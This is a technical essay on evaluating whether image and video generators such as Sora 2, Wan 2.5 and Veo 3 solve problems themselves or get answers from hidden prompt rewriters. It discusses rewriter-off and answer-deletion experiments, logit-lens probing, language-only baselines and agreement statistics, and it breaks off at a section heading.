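Almost all of Wan 2.5's success depended on the rewriter. Tong and colleagues published one of the rewritten prompts. The original problem was to find the number of children in a park with six girls and twice as many boys. The rewriter solved it in full and described a scene in which a hand writes "Girls = 6", then "Boys = 2 × 6 = 12" and then "Total kids = 6 + 12 = 18", after which a voice announces that the answer is 18.

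With the rewriter off, the video showed the problem with "kids" misspelled as "kirls". The text below it was "The answer is ... (final answer)", a placeholder that the generator had copied from the instructions without filling it in.

That copied placeholder also points to a weakness in the experiment. The original prompt is an instruction to solve a problem, and the generator may not have treated it as a request for an answer. The jump from 0 to 78.4% therefore combines the effect of supplying the answer with the effect of rephrasing the prompt. Tong and colleagues show one rewritten prompt but don't report how many rewritten prompts contained the right answer. Chu and colleagues later separated the two effects by using the same random seed in each run and deleting the answer from the prompt.

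With rewriting on, Wan 2.5 wrote the right answer more often than Sora 2 on all three tests: 78.4% against 75.7% on GSM8K, 74.1% against 69.1% on MMLU and 47.0% against 38.3% on MMMU. Some of these differences are small, and the questions may not have been exactly the same. But Wan 2.5 solved almost nothing with the rewriter off, so a system can evidently match Sora 2's written scores even if its generator can solve very few of the questions itself.

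### From Wan 2.5 to Sora 2

Tong and colleagues reason by analogy from Wan 2.5 to Sora 2. They "speculate" that Sora 2's ability to answer text questions originates from its prompt rewriter, and elsewhere write that it "might" do so.

OpenAI described this kind of prompt expansion for the first Sora in 2024, which is one reason to take the analogy seriously. If Sora 2 kept such a step, its language model could easily have solved the GSM8K problems. The alternative is that Sora 2 learned school mathematics mostly by learning to produce videos, and did it about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading language model.

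Sora 2's mathematics scores are weak evidence about which component solved the problems. Its spoken accuracy fell from 98.9% on GSM8K to 36.7% on AIME 2025, where GPT-5 scored 94.6%. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so they are hardly more difficult to say aloud than GSM8K answers. A rewriter could show this drop if it were a language model of moderate strength that answered quickly, without the long reasoning GPT-5 used. But AIME would also be harder for a generator that solved the problems itself.

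A failure by Wan 2.5's generator does not show that Sora 2's would fail too, because the two systems come from different companies and differ in ability. Sora 2 spoke the right answer to 98.9% of the GSM8K questions, while Wan 2.5 scored 31.9% even with its rewriter on. OpenAI may also have joined the language model and the generator more closely than Alibaba did, in which case there might be no separate rewriter to switch off.

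Tong and colleagues also tested other systems on a smaller set of 250 text questions. The video models Seedance 1.0 Pro and Wan2.2-TI2V-5B got every question wrong, while Veo 3.1 averaged 48.3% and MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 averaged 38.4%, both scored by last frame. Among image models, Nano Banana Pro reached 66.0% and BAGEL 8.9%. Such large differences could arise because some of these systems had a language model working on the prompt and others did not, or because some generators can't write legibly. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the rewriter setting for each system.

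Most of Sora 2's correct answers to text questions probably came from a hidden language model rather than from its video generator. The evidence is circumstantial, because no one in these experiments saw the text that the generator received.

The paper's abstract calls Sora 2 a "capable reasoner" and cites its 92% on MATH. It mentions an analysis of where the abilities come from but leaves out that the analysis pointed to a rewriter, so someone who reads only the abstract would probably credit the video generator with the mathematics.

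Repeating these tests on Sora 2 would be of limited use, even with access to the same version. More questions would make the scores more precise, but an evaluator still could not read or turn off any rewriting. A higher score from a newer video system also would not show that the video model produced the answers itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so a rewriter built on a similar model could supply nearly all the answers.

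### Puzzles that require drawing

The visual half of VideoThinkBench provides better evidence that Sora 2's generator can solve problems itself. It includes 1,050 eyeballing puzzles, 50 in each of 21 types, in which the system has to judge positions and angles by eye. In one type, Sora 2 has to extend three lines and mark the point where they meet, choosing from five labelled options.

Tong and colleagues graded Sora 2's answers by transcribing the option it named aloud, by locating the red mark in the last frame, and by taking a majority vote over every fifth frame of the video. The vote gave the best result, 40.2%, compared with 33.4% for the last frame, 28.0% for speech and 20% for guessing. Answering in text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.1%, GPT-5 29.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.5%.

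In some types of puzzle, Sora 2's drawings were right much more often than its spoken answers. When three lines had to meet, its drawings were right 88% of the time by majority vote and its spoken answers 22%. GPT-5 scored 16% on the same type. In another type, Sora 2 had to uncover a hidden strip and show which arc on the right continued the arc on the left. Its drawings were right 68% of the time and its spoken answers 12%. Voting over five separate videos raised the score for drawings to 90% and left the score for speech at 12%.

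These results are hard to explain if a language model supplied the answers. If it had chosen the right option and written it into the prompt, the voice in the video should have named that option, as the voice did in the Wan 2.5 example. Instead, the spoken answers were no more accurate than guessing, while the drawings were usually correct. The generator probably found the solution by continuing the lines. On the text questions, speech was usually more accurate than writing.

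However, the two puzzle types just described account for more than half of Sora 2's overall lead over GPT-5. On the other 19 types, the lead averages about 5 points, and in several, Sora 2's drawings scored close to chance. For finding the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle, its speech scored higher (48%) than its drawing (34%).

Sora 2 was similarly limited at solving mazes. It had to draw a red path between two dots, and a program checked that the path was unbroken and touched no wall. Sora 2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of the 50 hexagonal or 50 circular ones, for an average of 13.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. On a smaller set, none of the other video and image models that Tong and colleagues tested solved any mazes.

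Sora 2 had no such lead on the remaining visual tasks. It scored 66.2% on puzzles that involve finding the missing colour, size or shape in a pattern, while the three language models scored from 78.8% to 86.8%. Tong and colleagues graded Sora 2 on whichever frame came closest to the correct solution, which favours it, but they gave only the language models multiple-choice options on five of the ten puzzle types.

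All the systems failed almost every task in ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the system must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Sora 2 got 1.3% exactly right, GPT-5 0.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 5.3%. Tong and colleagues checked 100 of Sora 2's attempts by hand and judged 3 fully correct and 14 mostly correct. In 42, Sora 2 had left the output grid untouched. Showing Sora 2 several example pairs instead of one raised the number of grids with at least 65% of their pixels right from 95 to 130 out of 1,000.

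Tong and colleagues did not run the visual tasks on Wan 2.5 with the rewriter off. The case that Sora 2's generator solved such tasks itself therefore rests mainly on the gap between its drawings and its speech, and on mazes that the language models in the comparison could not solve. A rewriter that didn't know the solution may still have helped by describing more clearly what to draw.

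## What changes when the rewriter is switched off or the answer is deleted?

Nobody outside OpenAI could read or stop any rewriting inside Sora 2, so its evaluators had to argue by analogy. Chu and colleagues used systems that allow more control and ran the same kinds of test items with the rewriter off and on, with the answer deleted from the rewritten prompt, and with the answer written into the prompt by hand. They also compared some models' written reasoning with the pictures that followed, and looked for the answer in the numbers that a text encoder passes to its generator.

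### The test card

Every item is a picture of a card with a title, a printed question and an empty box labelled "Write the answer here:". Image systems receive the card as a picture to edit, and video systems receive it as the first frame. The default instruction for every item is "Complete the task shown on the card. Keep everything else on the card unchanged." It does not contain the question, so the system has to read the question from the picture.

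The six tasks differ in how much of the answer is already visible on the card.

| Task | What the system has to write | Items in the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | A random string printed on the card | 200 |
| Instruction | A word changed by a rule, such as spelling it backwards | 216 |
| Context | A word from a short passage about named people | 300 |
| Visual | The answer to a question about coloured shapes | 400 |
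| Arithmetic | The value of a short expression | 300 |
| Factual | A fact, such as a capital city or a chemical symbol | 579 |

The Copy task is a useful control because it requires no reasoning. A system that leaves the box empty on Copy may not be treating the card as something to fill in, or may be unable to write legibly. Its failures on Arithmetic are then weak evidence that it can't do arithmetic.

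The judge, a multimodal language model called Qwen3.8-Max, transcribes the text in the box. It doesn't see the question or the correct answer, so it can't use them to read a smudged number as the correct one. The transcription must match the answer exactly, apart from spacing and, on some tasks, capitalization. For videos, the judge reads eight evenly spaced frames, and the main score uses the last one. Chu and colleagues do not report a human check of the transcriptions, but many of the failures were empty boxes, which are hard to misread.

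### Switching the rewriter off

The switch-off test used three Alibaba systems that have the `prompt_extend` setting: the image models Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro and Wan2.6-Image and the video model Wan 3.0. Chu and colleagues used the two image models to edit pictures, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image Edit API reference* shows the setting in requests of that kind.

Each item had the same card, instruction and random seed in both conditions. The seed is a number that sets the generator's random starting noise. Alibaba Cloud warns that the same seed can still give different results, but Chu and colleagues found that repeated runs matched to within 0.55 grey levels, a difference too small to see. Chance differences in the starting noise therefore can't explain the results.

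With the rewriter off, all three systems scored zero on every task. With it on, they scored as follows.

| System | Copy (%) | Instruction (%) | Context (%) | Visual (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Factual (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Wan2.6-Image | 30 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Wan 3.0 (last frame) | 90 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 83.3 |

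Every score for a single task is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten items per task and sixty per system. The totals are consistent with this, since 91.7% is 55 of 60, 81.7% is 49 of 60 and 83.3% is 50 of 60.

Sixty items are enough to show that the rewriter matters, since the scores went from 0 to at least 49, but they are less informative about how close to zero the generators' own ability is. A generator that could solve 5% of such cards would get none of 60 right about one time in 20 (0.95^60 = 0.046). On a single task with ten items, even a generator that could solve 25% would score zero about one time in 18 (0.75^10 = 0.056). So these generators can't solve a large share of the cards under this setup, but they might be able to solve a few arithmetic problems.

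The zeros are also hard to interpret. With the rewriter off, the two image models left the box empty on every card, including the Copy cards, and Wan 3.0 either left it empty or wrote scribbles such as "#ab)". An empty box may only mean that the generator did not write anything in response to "complete the task", which is different from giving a wrong answer.

The rewriter may have helped both by making this vague instruction explicit and by supplying the answer. Switching it off removes both kinds of help, as in the earlier test on Wan 2.5. Wan 3.0 provides slightly better evidence because its fixed instruction explicitly asked for the answer in the answer box, and it still failed. But Alibaba's listed response fields don't include the rewritten prompt, so an outside evaluator can't check whether the correct pictures came from prompts that contained the answer.

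With the rewriter on, both image models in the table were better at recalling facts than at copying a string printed on the card. That would be strange if the generator read the card and answered by itself. It makes more sense if a language model described the card in words, since "Madrid" is easier to pass on and spell than a random string. But each task had only ten items, so this is weak evidence.

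### Deleting only the answer

The answer-deletion test requires access to the rewritten prompt, so Chu and colleagues ran it on generators whose prompts they could edit. A rewriter read the card and wrote a detailed prompt. Qwen3.8-Max then removed every trace of the answer, including accented variants, versions spelled letter by letter, and leftovers such as the ", D.C." of "Washington, D.C."

When the answer was deleted from the full rewrite, reported scores fell from 86.0% to 0% for the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 and from 98.3% to 0% for the video generator MiniMax-H3.

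The two figures in each pair cover different tasks, however. The scores with the full rewrite are averages over all the tasks, but Chu and colleagues ran deletion only on Factual and Arithmetic. They chose these two because, unlike on Copy, a generator can't read the answers off the card. The next table compares scores on the same tasks for the four open image editors. Factual has two scores because it had two sets of questions.

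| Image editor | Full rewrite, all tasks (%) | Full rewrite, Factual (%) | Full rewrite, Arithmetic (%) | Answer deleted, Factual and Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 86.0 | 95 and 90 | 92 | 0 |
| FLUX.3-klein | 83.4 | 92 and 90 | 78 | 0 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 55.5 | 57 and 57 | 73 | 0 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 20.4 | 37 and 45 | 25 | 0 |

The mismatch makes the headline fall smaller than the like-for-like one, because all four editors did better on Factual and Arithmetic combined than on the full set of tasks.

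Among the other video generators, OmniWeaving fell from 24.0% to 0 and Cosmos3 from 13.6% to 0. Wan2.2's fall from 0.7% to 0 is almost no evidence, because it could hardly write an answer even with the full rewrite. Wan2.2 and OmniWeaving received the same rewritten prompts, so the gap between their original scores must come from the generators. If a benchmark had reported only system scores, readers could not have told whether the gap came from the generators or from different rewriters.

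Some of the rewriters differed from the ones customers get. Qwen3.8-Max replaced any vendor's rewriter that was unavailable or depended on a hosted model, and the prompts for MiniMax-H3 followed the vendor's published prompt guide. The full-rewrite scores may therefore be higher or lower than those of the finished products. This doesn't affect the comparison with deletion, which started from the same prompts.

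#### Could deletion remove more than the answer?

Leftover traces of the answer would have raised the scores above zero, so they aren't a concern here. A greater concern is that deleting the answer can leave a prompt that no longer asks for it. Suppose a rewriter produces `Write "Madrid" in the box in black capitals`. If an editor deletes only the city, the prompt becomes `Write "" in the box in black capitals`. A generator that follows this faithfully will leave the box blank, even if it could have responded to "write the capital of Spain".

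When a rewrite contained only the answer, Chu and colleagues replaced it with the words "the answer". That avoids an empty prompt, but a generator might copy those words into its output, as Wan 2.5 did with a placeholder. It is also unclear how much of the working the editor left in the arithmetic prompts. If it removed "18" but left "12 + 6", the generators failed at a single addition, but if it removed the working too, the test took away more than the answer.

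A better test would replace the answer with a description of it, or with a wrong answer of the same kind. If the text gave Lisbon as the capital of Spain and the generator drew "Lisbon", it would clearly be following the text. Chu and colleagues report neither variant.

Even so, deleting the answer gives much better evidence that the rewriter supplied it than switching the rewriter off does. The score with the answer deleted (D) and the score with no rewriting (N) were both zero for the four image editors, so the whole gain counts as supplying the answer and none as rephrasing. Rephrasing may still have helped once the answer was there, but this order of steps would not show that.

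### Giving the generator the answer

A render test checks whether a generator can draw an answer it is given. In the version by Chu and colleagues, the prompt might tell the model to write "Madrid", the capital of Spain, in the answer box. They ran this test on four unified models and compared the results with each model's scores with thinking mode off and on.

| Unified model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Answer supplied (%) |
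|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | 18.7 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 27.0 |
| BAGEL | 0.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| InternVL-U | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

SenseNova's 18.7% with thinking off comes almost entirely from Copy, where it scored 87%. It scored 5% on Visual, 2% on Arithmetic and 0 on Factual. So without any written reasoning, SenseNova could read the card, respond to the vague instruction and write legibly in the box, but it still failed almost every question whose answer it had to work out. The empty-box problem does not arise here. These scores are probably the paper's best evidence that an existing generator can handle every part of the task except the reasoning.

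The other three models' zeros are much less informative. BAGEL wrote the answer on only 13.3% of cards even when the prompt contained it, so it would have produced few correct cards even if its generation module could solve every problem.

A low render score can also result from the prompt. Chu and colleagues report 13.3% for BAGEL in their main results but 46.7% on a separate set of 450 items, before any further training. They tested rendering in the four open image editors only after some extra training in writing supplied text, and the editors then wrote 52.5% to 99.0% of the answers correctly.

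In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the way the answer reaches the generator had an even larger effect. Their prompts imply a picture without describing it. For example, a story may add and remove objects, and the model has to draw the number that remains. They tested eight open unified models under three conditions. The generation module received the request alone, the request with the model's full reasoning, or only the final prompt that the model wrote at the end of its reasoning.

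BAGEL scored 6.6% directly, 17.8% with its full reasoning and 62.6% with only the final prompt. All eight models did best with only the final prompt, although the full reasoning also contained it. Repeating BAGEL's final prompt eight times lowered its score by only 6 points, so length was not the main cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that numbers and objects mentioned in the earlier steps distract the generation module. On the task that asks for a short piece of text, BAGEL's score rose from 11% to 86%, so it can write well in a new picture from a clean prompt, even though it wrote poorly on the cards.

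In their own render test, they gave BAGEL descriptions that people had checked against the right answer. It scored 69.6%, only 7 points above its score with its own final prompts. About 30% of its pictures were still wrong, and a reasoning mistake in the prompt can't explain those errors.

These results complicate the earlier accuracy formula, S = L·r + (1 − L)·g, because the rendering rate r depends on both the generator and the form in which it receives the answer. An evaluator who measures r with one kind of prompt can't safely apply that value to a system that uses another.

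### Reading the reasoning item by item

An evaluator can also check whether the text a unified model writes in thinking mode contains the answer. SenseNova's pictures were right on 287 of the 290 items whose reasoning contained the answer and on 1 of the other 10, for an overall score of 96.0%.

A stricter check of the formula takes r from the render test, which used different pictures. With a render score of 99.7% and an L of 96.7% (290 of 300), the formula predicts 96.4%, not counting problems the generator solves alone. This is within half a point of the measured score, so thinking mode and a supplied answer seem to have nearly the same effect on SenseNova.

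The same check fails badly for InternVL-U, whose reasoning contained the answer on only 148 of 300 items. With its render score of 1.3%, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 0.6%, but InternVL-U drew 36 of the 148 answers correctly and scored 12.0%. Chu and colleagues rightly cite the low render score as a sign that InternVL-U writes supplied answers unreliably, but it evidently did much better with its own reasoning than with the evaluators' prompt. Perhaps the reasoning also described how to write the answer.

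None of InternVL-U's pictures was right on the 152 items where its reasoning lacked the answer. SenseNova's result of 1 right out of 10 is less informative, because its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%.

Emu3.5 can produce the correct answer without its generation module receiving it. Asked in text, it answered 34.3% of items correctly, and when evaluators supplied the answers, it drew 27.0% of them. If its own answers reached the generation module, it should score around 9% (0.343 × 0.270), but it scored only 0.5% in thinking mode.

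The match between reasoning and pictures is only a correlation. Items on which the reasoning went wrong may have been harder in other ways, for example because the card was difficult to read. Turning thinking off rules out some of these other explanations, since SenseNova's score fell from 96.0% to 18.7%. But thinking can also help by planning the layout, just as a rewriter can help by rephrasing, and Chu and colleagues did not delete answers from the unified models' reasoning. The evidence that the reasoning supplies the answer is therefore somewhat weaker for these models than the corresponding evidence for the image editors.

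An independent experiment found that thinking mode had a large effect on BAGEL, though the model had gained almost nothing from it on the cards. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, asked for pictures whose content depends on a calculation or a chain of rules. In one prompt, BAGEL had to draw as many erasers as 3 − 2. In another, A stood for 1, 1 stood for a cat, and BAGEL had to draw the animal that A represented. All the numerical answers were below seven, so that BAGEL would not fail just because it can't draw many objects. For the symbol chains, it had to get both prompts in a pair right, which made guessing difficult.

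BAGEL averaged 3% with thinking off and 51% with it on. On the symbol chains, it scored zero without thinking, and 75%, 57% and 46% with it as the chains grew longer. The answers here were objects instead of writing, so BAGEL's trouble with writing on cards did not affect these scores. Its 0.7% on the cards in thinking mode is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking can help it. As with the cards, the on-off comparison does not show whether the gain came from having the answer in the prompt or from better wording, although better wording alone is unlikely to identify which animal A stands for.

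### Looking for the answer in the encoder's output

When run as chat models, the text encoders of the four image editors correctly answered 86% to 88% of one set of Factual questions and 83% to 100% of the Arithmetic items. The answer may therefore have reached the generator anyway, in the numbers the encoder passes on.

Chu and colleagues examined those numbers in Qwen-Image-2.1 with a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally ends by converting its internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an image system, the generator receives the state and nobody carries out that last conversion. The logit lens carries it out. With h for the state at one position,

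p = softmax(W·LN(h))

where LN is the encoder's own final normalisation, W is its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of tokens, and no one has to train a new model to get it.

For 140 of 150 Factual questions, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens, but the generator didn't write the correct answer to any of them.

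This is good evidence that something related to the answer was present, but it is weaker than it sounds because the test checked only the answer's first token and counted any rank in the top ten. One question type asks for a continent, and a list of ten can include every continent, so wrong answers could pass along with the right one. Chu and colleagues do not report a comparison with plausible wrong answers, which would show how specific the information was.

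A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of language models that pass their input repeatedly through the same layers, makes this point about the logit lens and includes experiments that test whether altering the internal states changes the output. For Qwen-Image-2.1, the missing answers suggest that the generator did not use the information, at least not to write the answer. A likely reason is the training on captions described earlier, which rarely requires a generator to extract a fact that the prompt does not state.

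A generator may be able to use information in one setting that it leaves unused in another. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) asked unified models questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. The researchers then replaced "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing" with the rescaled internal state from the word "animal". Without additional training, the model's own image generator often drew an elephant.

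They repeated this with sixteen such questions, counting only those that a model had answered correctly without naming the object. In all five models tested, the generator drew the unnamed object for at least two thirds of the counted questions. Text readouts of the same states, including the logit lens, put the object in the top ten for at most four questions per model. Qwen-Image-2.1 showed the reverse, since the answer appeared in the logit lens but the generator did not draw it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the logit lens to measure what a generator can get out of a state.

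The experiment does not show that generators solve problems unaided, because the text part of the model had already identified the animal, and the researchers had to choose the right state and insert it into an explicit drawing request. The objects were also easier to draw than written answers. Results were weaker in a stricter test, which used pairs of descriptions ending in the same word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. Show-o2 drew both objects correctly for 8 of 30 pairs, HunyuanImage-3.0 for 6, SenseNova-U1 for 4 and BAGEL for 2. The results for SenseNova-U1 and BAGEL were not clearly better than chance.

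## What does comparison with a language model alone show?

In a language-only baseline, the evaluator gives a language model the same task without the generator and records its score. Unlike most of the tests described so far, this does not require a switch, an editable prompt or access to a model's internal states. If the language model fails, a similar model inside the finished system probably did not supply the answers.

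If the language model succeeds, the evaluator learns much less, because the model could have supplied the system's answer but may not have done so. For example, the text encoders in Chu and colleagues' image editors could give most of the answers that the editors failed to draw.

The earlier formula, S = L·r + (1 − L)·g, makes the argument more exact. The drawing rate r can't exceed 1, so the system's score S can't exceed L + (1 − L)·g. Rearranging gives a minimum for the generator's success rate on the tasks that the language model fails:

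g ≥ (S − L)/(1 − L)

Suppose a video system solves 60% of a set of puzzles and a language model alone solves 20%. Even if the video correctly showed every solution the language model found, the generator must have solved at least (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 50% of the puzzles the language model did not solve. If the language model scores as high as the system or higher, this minimum is zero or less, and the comparison gives no evidence that the generator can solve anything. The formula assumes that the language model tested alone is at least as good at the task as the one inside the system.

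### The check on Veo 3

Much of the case that Veo 3's generator can reason depends on this kind of argument, as does the interpretation of Sora 2's lead over language models on some visual puzzles. The argument would not work for the Sudoku that Wiedemer and colleagues thought a language model had probably solved, because the 4×4 grid had only three empty cells and a rewriter can easily put three digits into a prompt. Veo 3 completed the grid correctly in 8 of 12 videos.

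Mazes are the best documented of the three tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve from a picture (the others are robot navigation and visual symmetry). The first frame showed a maze, and Veo 3 had to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. The evaluation tracked the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. There were 50 mazes of each size, and Veo 3 generated ten videos per maze. It solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes in at least one of the ten videos.

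Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mazes by listing the squares along the path. Wiedemer and colleagues tried to make this easier by marking the start and end with squares instead of circles, so that everything fitted a grid. Gemini still generally struggled with mazes given as images. With mazes typed out as text, using "#" for walls, it beat Veo 3 on small mazes but fell behind on 9×9 ones. The paper plots these scores without listing them and gives no figures for Gemini on navigation or symmetry.

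This is fairly good evidence that Veo 3's generator found the paths. The typed prompt explained the rules but did not describe the walls, so a rewriter that received only the prompt could not have solved any maze. A rewriter that also received the picture would have faced the same task that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with.

One of Veo 3's failures shows why a language model's success would have been weaker evidence. Asked to solve a set of linear equations on a blackboard, Veo 3 produced hallucinated text, although a good language model can solve such equations easily. Either the rewriter did not supply the solution or the generator could not write it.

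### How good a substitute is the language model?

A language model that can't reliably solve a maze may still solve it sometimes, and Veo 3 had ten attempts. Since rewriting is partly random, each attempt could have started from a different prompt. Suppose the rewriter had a 14% chance of finding the right path on each attempt, independent of the others, and the generator always followed that path. The system would solve 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78% of mazes within ten attempts, which matches Veo 3's score. Video generators are unlikely to follow written directions that well, so this probably isn't what happened. But a fair baseline would give the language model ten attempts too.

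The language model in the baseline may also differ from the one in the system. Google Cloud describes Veo's rewriter as Gemini, but it may not be Gemini 2.5 Pro, the baseline model. The actual rewriter was probably no better at mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model at the time and was prompted to think step by step and correct its errors.

That argument would be much weaker for a new video system. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave image-reading language models 100 maze pictures and another 10 very hard ones. The models had to give the exact shortest path or recognise that none existed. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), all the proprietary models solved at least 82.2% of a different set of mazes in a single turn. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the baseline with current models before they credit a new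 generator with solving mazes.

The time a model has to reason can matter as much as which model it is. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes and took 2.4 seconds on average. At medium reasoning effort, it solved 96 and took 28.6 seconds. A vendor might not allow a rewriter half a minute of reasoning, and an outside evaluator usually can't find out how much time it gets.

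#### Pictures and text as input

Language models often fail on a picture of a problem that they can solve in text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes from pictures and 80 from text grids, at the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from pictures and 90 from text grids. In *Lost in the Grid*, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 84.4% of mazes from text and 46.7% from images when it could play them interactively. It was also worse at locating things in images (27.1%) than in text (77.5%).

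The baseline should therefore use the same input as the rewriter. For the Veo mazes, that input is an image, so Gemini's success with small text mazes does not show that a rewriter solved the Veo mazes. For a word problem typed into the prompt, the input is text. If a language model failed on a photograph of that problem, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the rewriter could not have answered it.

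#### Help from a model that can't solve the task

Even a rewriter that can't solve a task can raise the score by rephrasing the prompt. In the symmetry task, Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right half. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts. With random patterns, Veo 3 got 4% right when the prompt asked for a realistic animation "completing the pattern", and 68% when the prompt asked it to reflect the pattern instantly along the central, vertical axis. For recognisable shapes, the scores ranged from 8% to 48%.

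A rewriter could turn the worst prompt into the best one without working out the colour of any square. Gemini's failure at symmetry makes it unlikely that a rewriter supplied the answers, but it doesn't show how much of Veo 3's score depended on rephrasing. If the rewriter only rephrased the prompt, the generator would still deserve credit for working out the pattern. However, comparisons could mislead, because two equally good generators could score 64 points apart if only one had a rewriter that chose the right words.

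### Removing the picture from picture questions

Researchers who test whether models understand pictures have long used a related control, in which they ask the question without the picture. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the question's wording, general knowledge or familiarity with the benchmark.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks without the pictures or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every image-reading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

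The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the pictures can be misleading, because guessing also produces right answers. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without, so it kept 71%. But random guessing would score 20%, about a third of 61.5%. Counting only the accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20) = 57%, which is still a lot for a test of reading microscope images.

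The results vary between benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the picture added only 1.2 percentage points on a medical test but 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Text alone is not enough to answer all picture questions, so evaluators need to run the text-only control on each benchmark they use.

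This work also shows that the instructions can distort a baseline. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks tested than when they asked the question without mentioning the missing picture. They suggest that the model picks up on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though the picture were there, but this explanation is uncertain. Evaluators of image systems face a similar problem, because a language model may perform differently in a chat than when it follows a rewriter's standing instructions. The best baseline would therefore use those instructions.

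Asadi and colleagues recommend removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. With three models, that left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. The rule is too strict for multiple-choice tests. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), and the rule would discard those questions. Evaluators of image generators would lose good tasks in the same way if they dropped every multiple-choice task that any language model got right once.

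### Comparing answers item by item

Total scores can't show whether two systems solve the same tasks. If an image system and a language model both score 60%, the language model may be supplying the image system's answers, or the two may be solving mostly different tasks.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), a preprint on speech models, compared individual answers. The models take in sound directly and reply in text, so in principle they can use tone and emphasis that a transcript leaves out. Billa asked whether they do, or whether they in effect transcribe the speech and then reason about the words, as a pipeline with a separate recogniser would.

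For each open speech model, Billa built a pipeline that combined the speech recogniser Whisper with the model's backbone, the language model it was built on. The backbone was Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. This is a matched-backbone comparison. If the pipeline used a different language model, it and the speech model might disagree just because one language model reasons better.

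The comparison works best on text-sufficient tasks, for which the transcript contains everything needed to find the answer. Billa writes this condition as

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The expression I(A; Y | T) stands for how much more the audio reveals about the answer to someone who already has the transcript. Sorting news stories by topic meets this condition, but recognising sarcasm often doesn't.

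Billa predicts that when a transcript contains enough information for a task, a speech model and its matched pipeline should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This doesn't strictly follow, because two models can use the same information differently. Strong agreement is therefore good evidence of a shared process, but disagreement doesn't prove that the speech model used the speaker's tone.

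#### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two systems each label 100 film reviews as positive or negative. Each uses each label 50 times and gets 80 reviews right, for an accuracy of 80%. They agree on all 100 reviews if they get the same 20 wrong, but on only 60 if they have no mistakes in common.

Cohen's kappa measures this agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the systems agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each system uses each label. In the example, p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the mistakes coincide and (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 when they don't.

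Two accurate systems will have a positive kappa even if they work in unrelated ways, because both are usually right. If the mistakes in the example were independent, the systems would agree on about 68 reviews, which gives a kappa of 0.36. A kappa is easier to interpret when compared with the value for unrelated systems of the same accuracy.

#### Shared wrong answers and McNemar's test

Wrong answers are more informative, because a question with more than two options can be answered wrongly in several ways. Billa took the items that both systems got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. If mistakes were random, the systems would match on 1/(C − 1) of these items, where C is the number of options, or one in three for four options. Even unrelated systems could exceed this rate, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

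McNemar's test checks whether one system is better overall. If one system alone is right on b items and the other alone on c items, the usual statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

A large value means that the difference in accuracy is probably not due to chance, but systems can still behave differently when the value is small. In the film example where the systems make mistakes on different reviews, b and c are both 20, so the statistic is zero even though the systems disagree on 40 reviews.

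### Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

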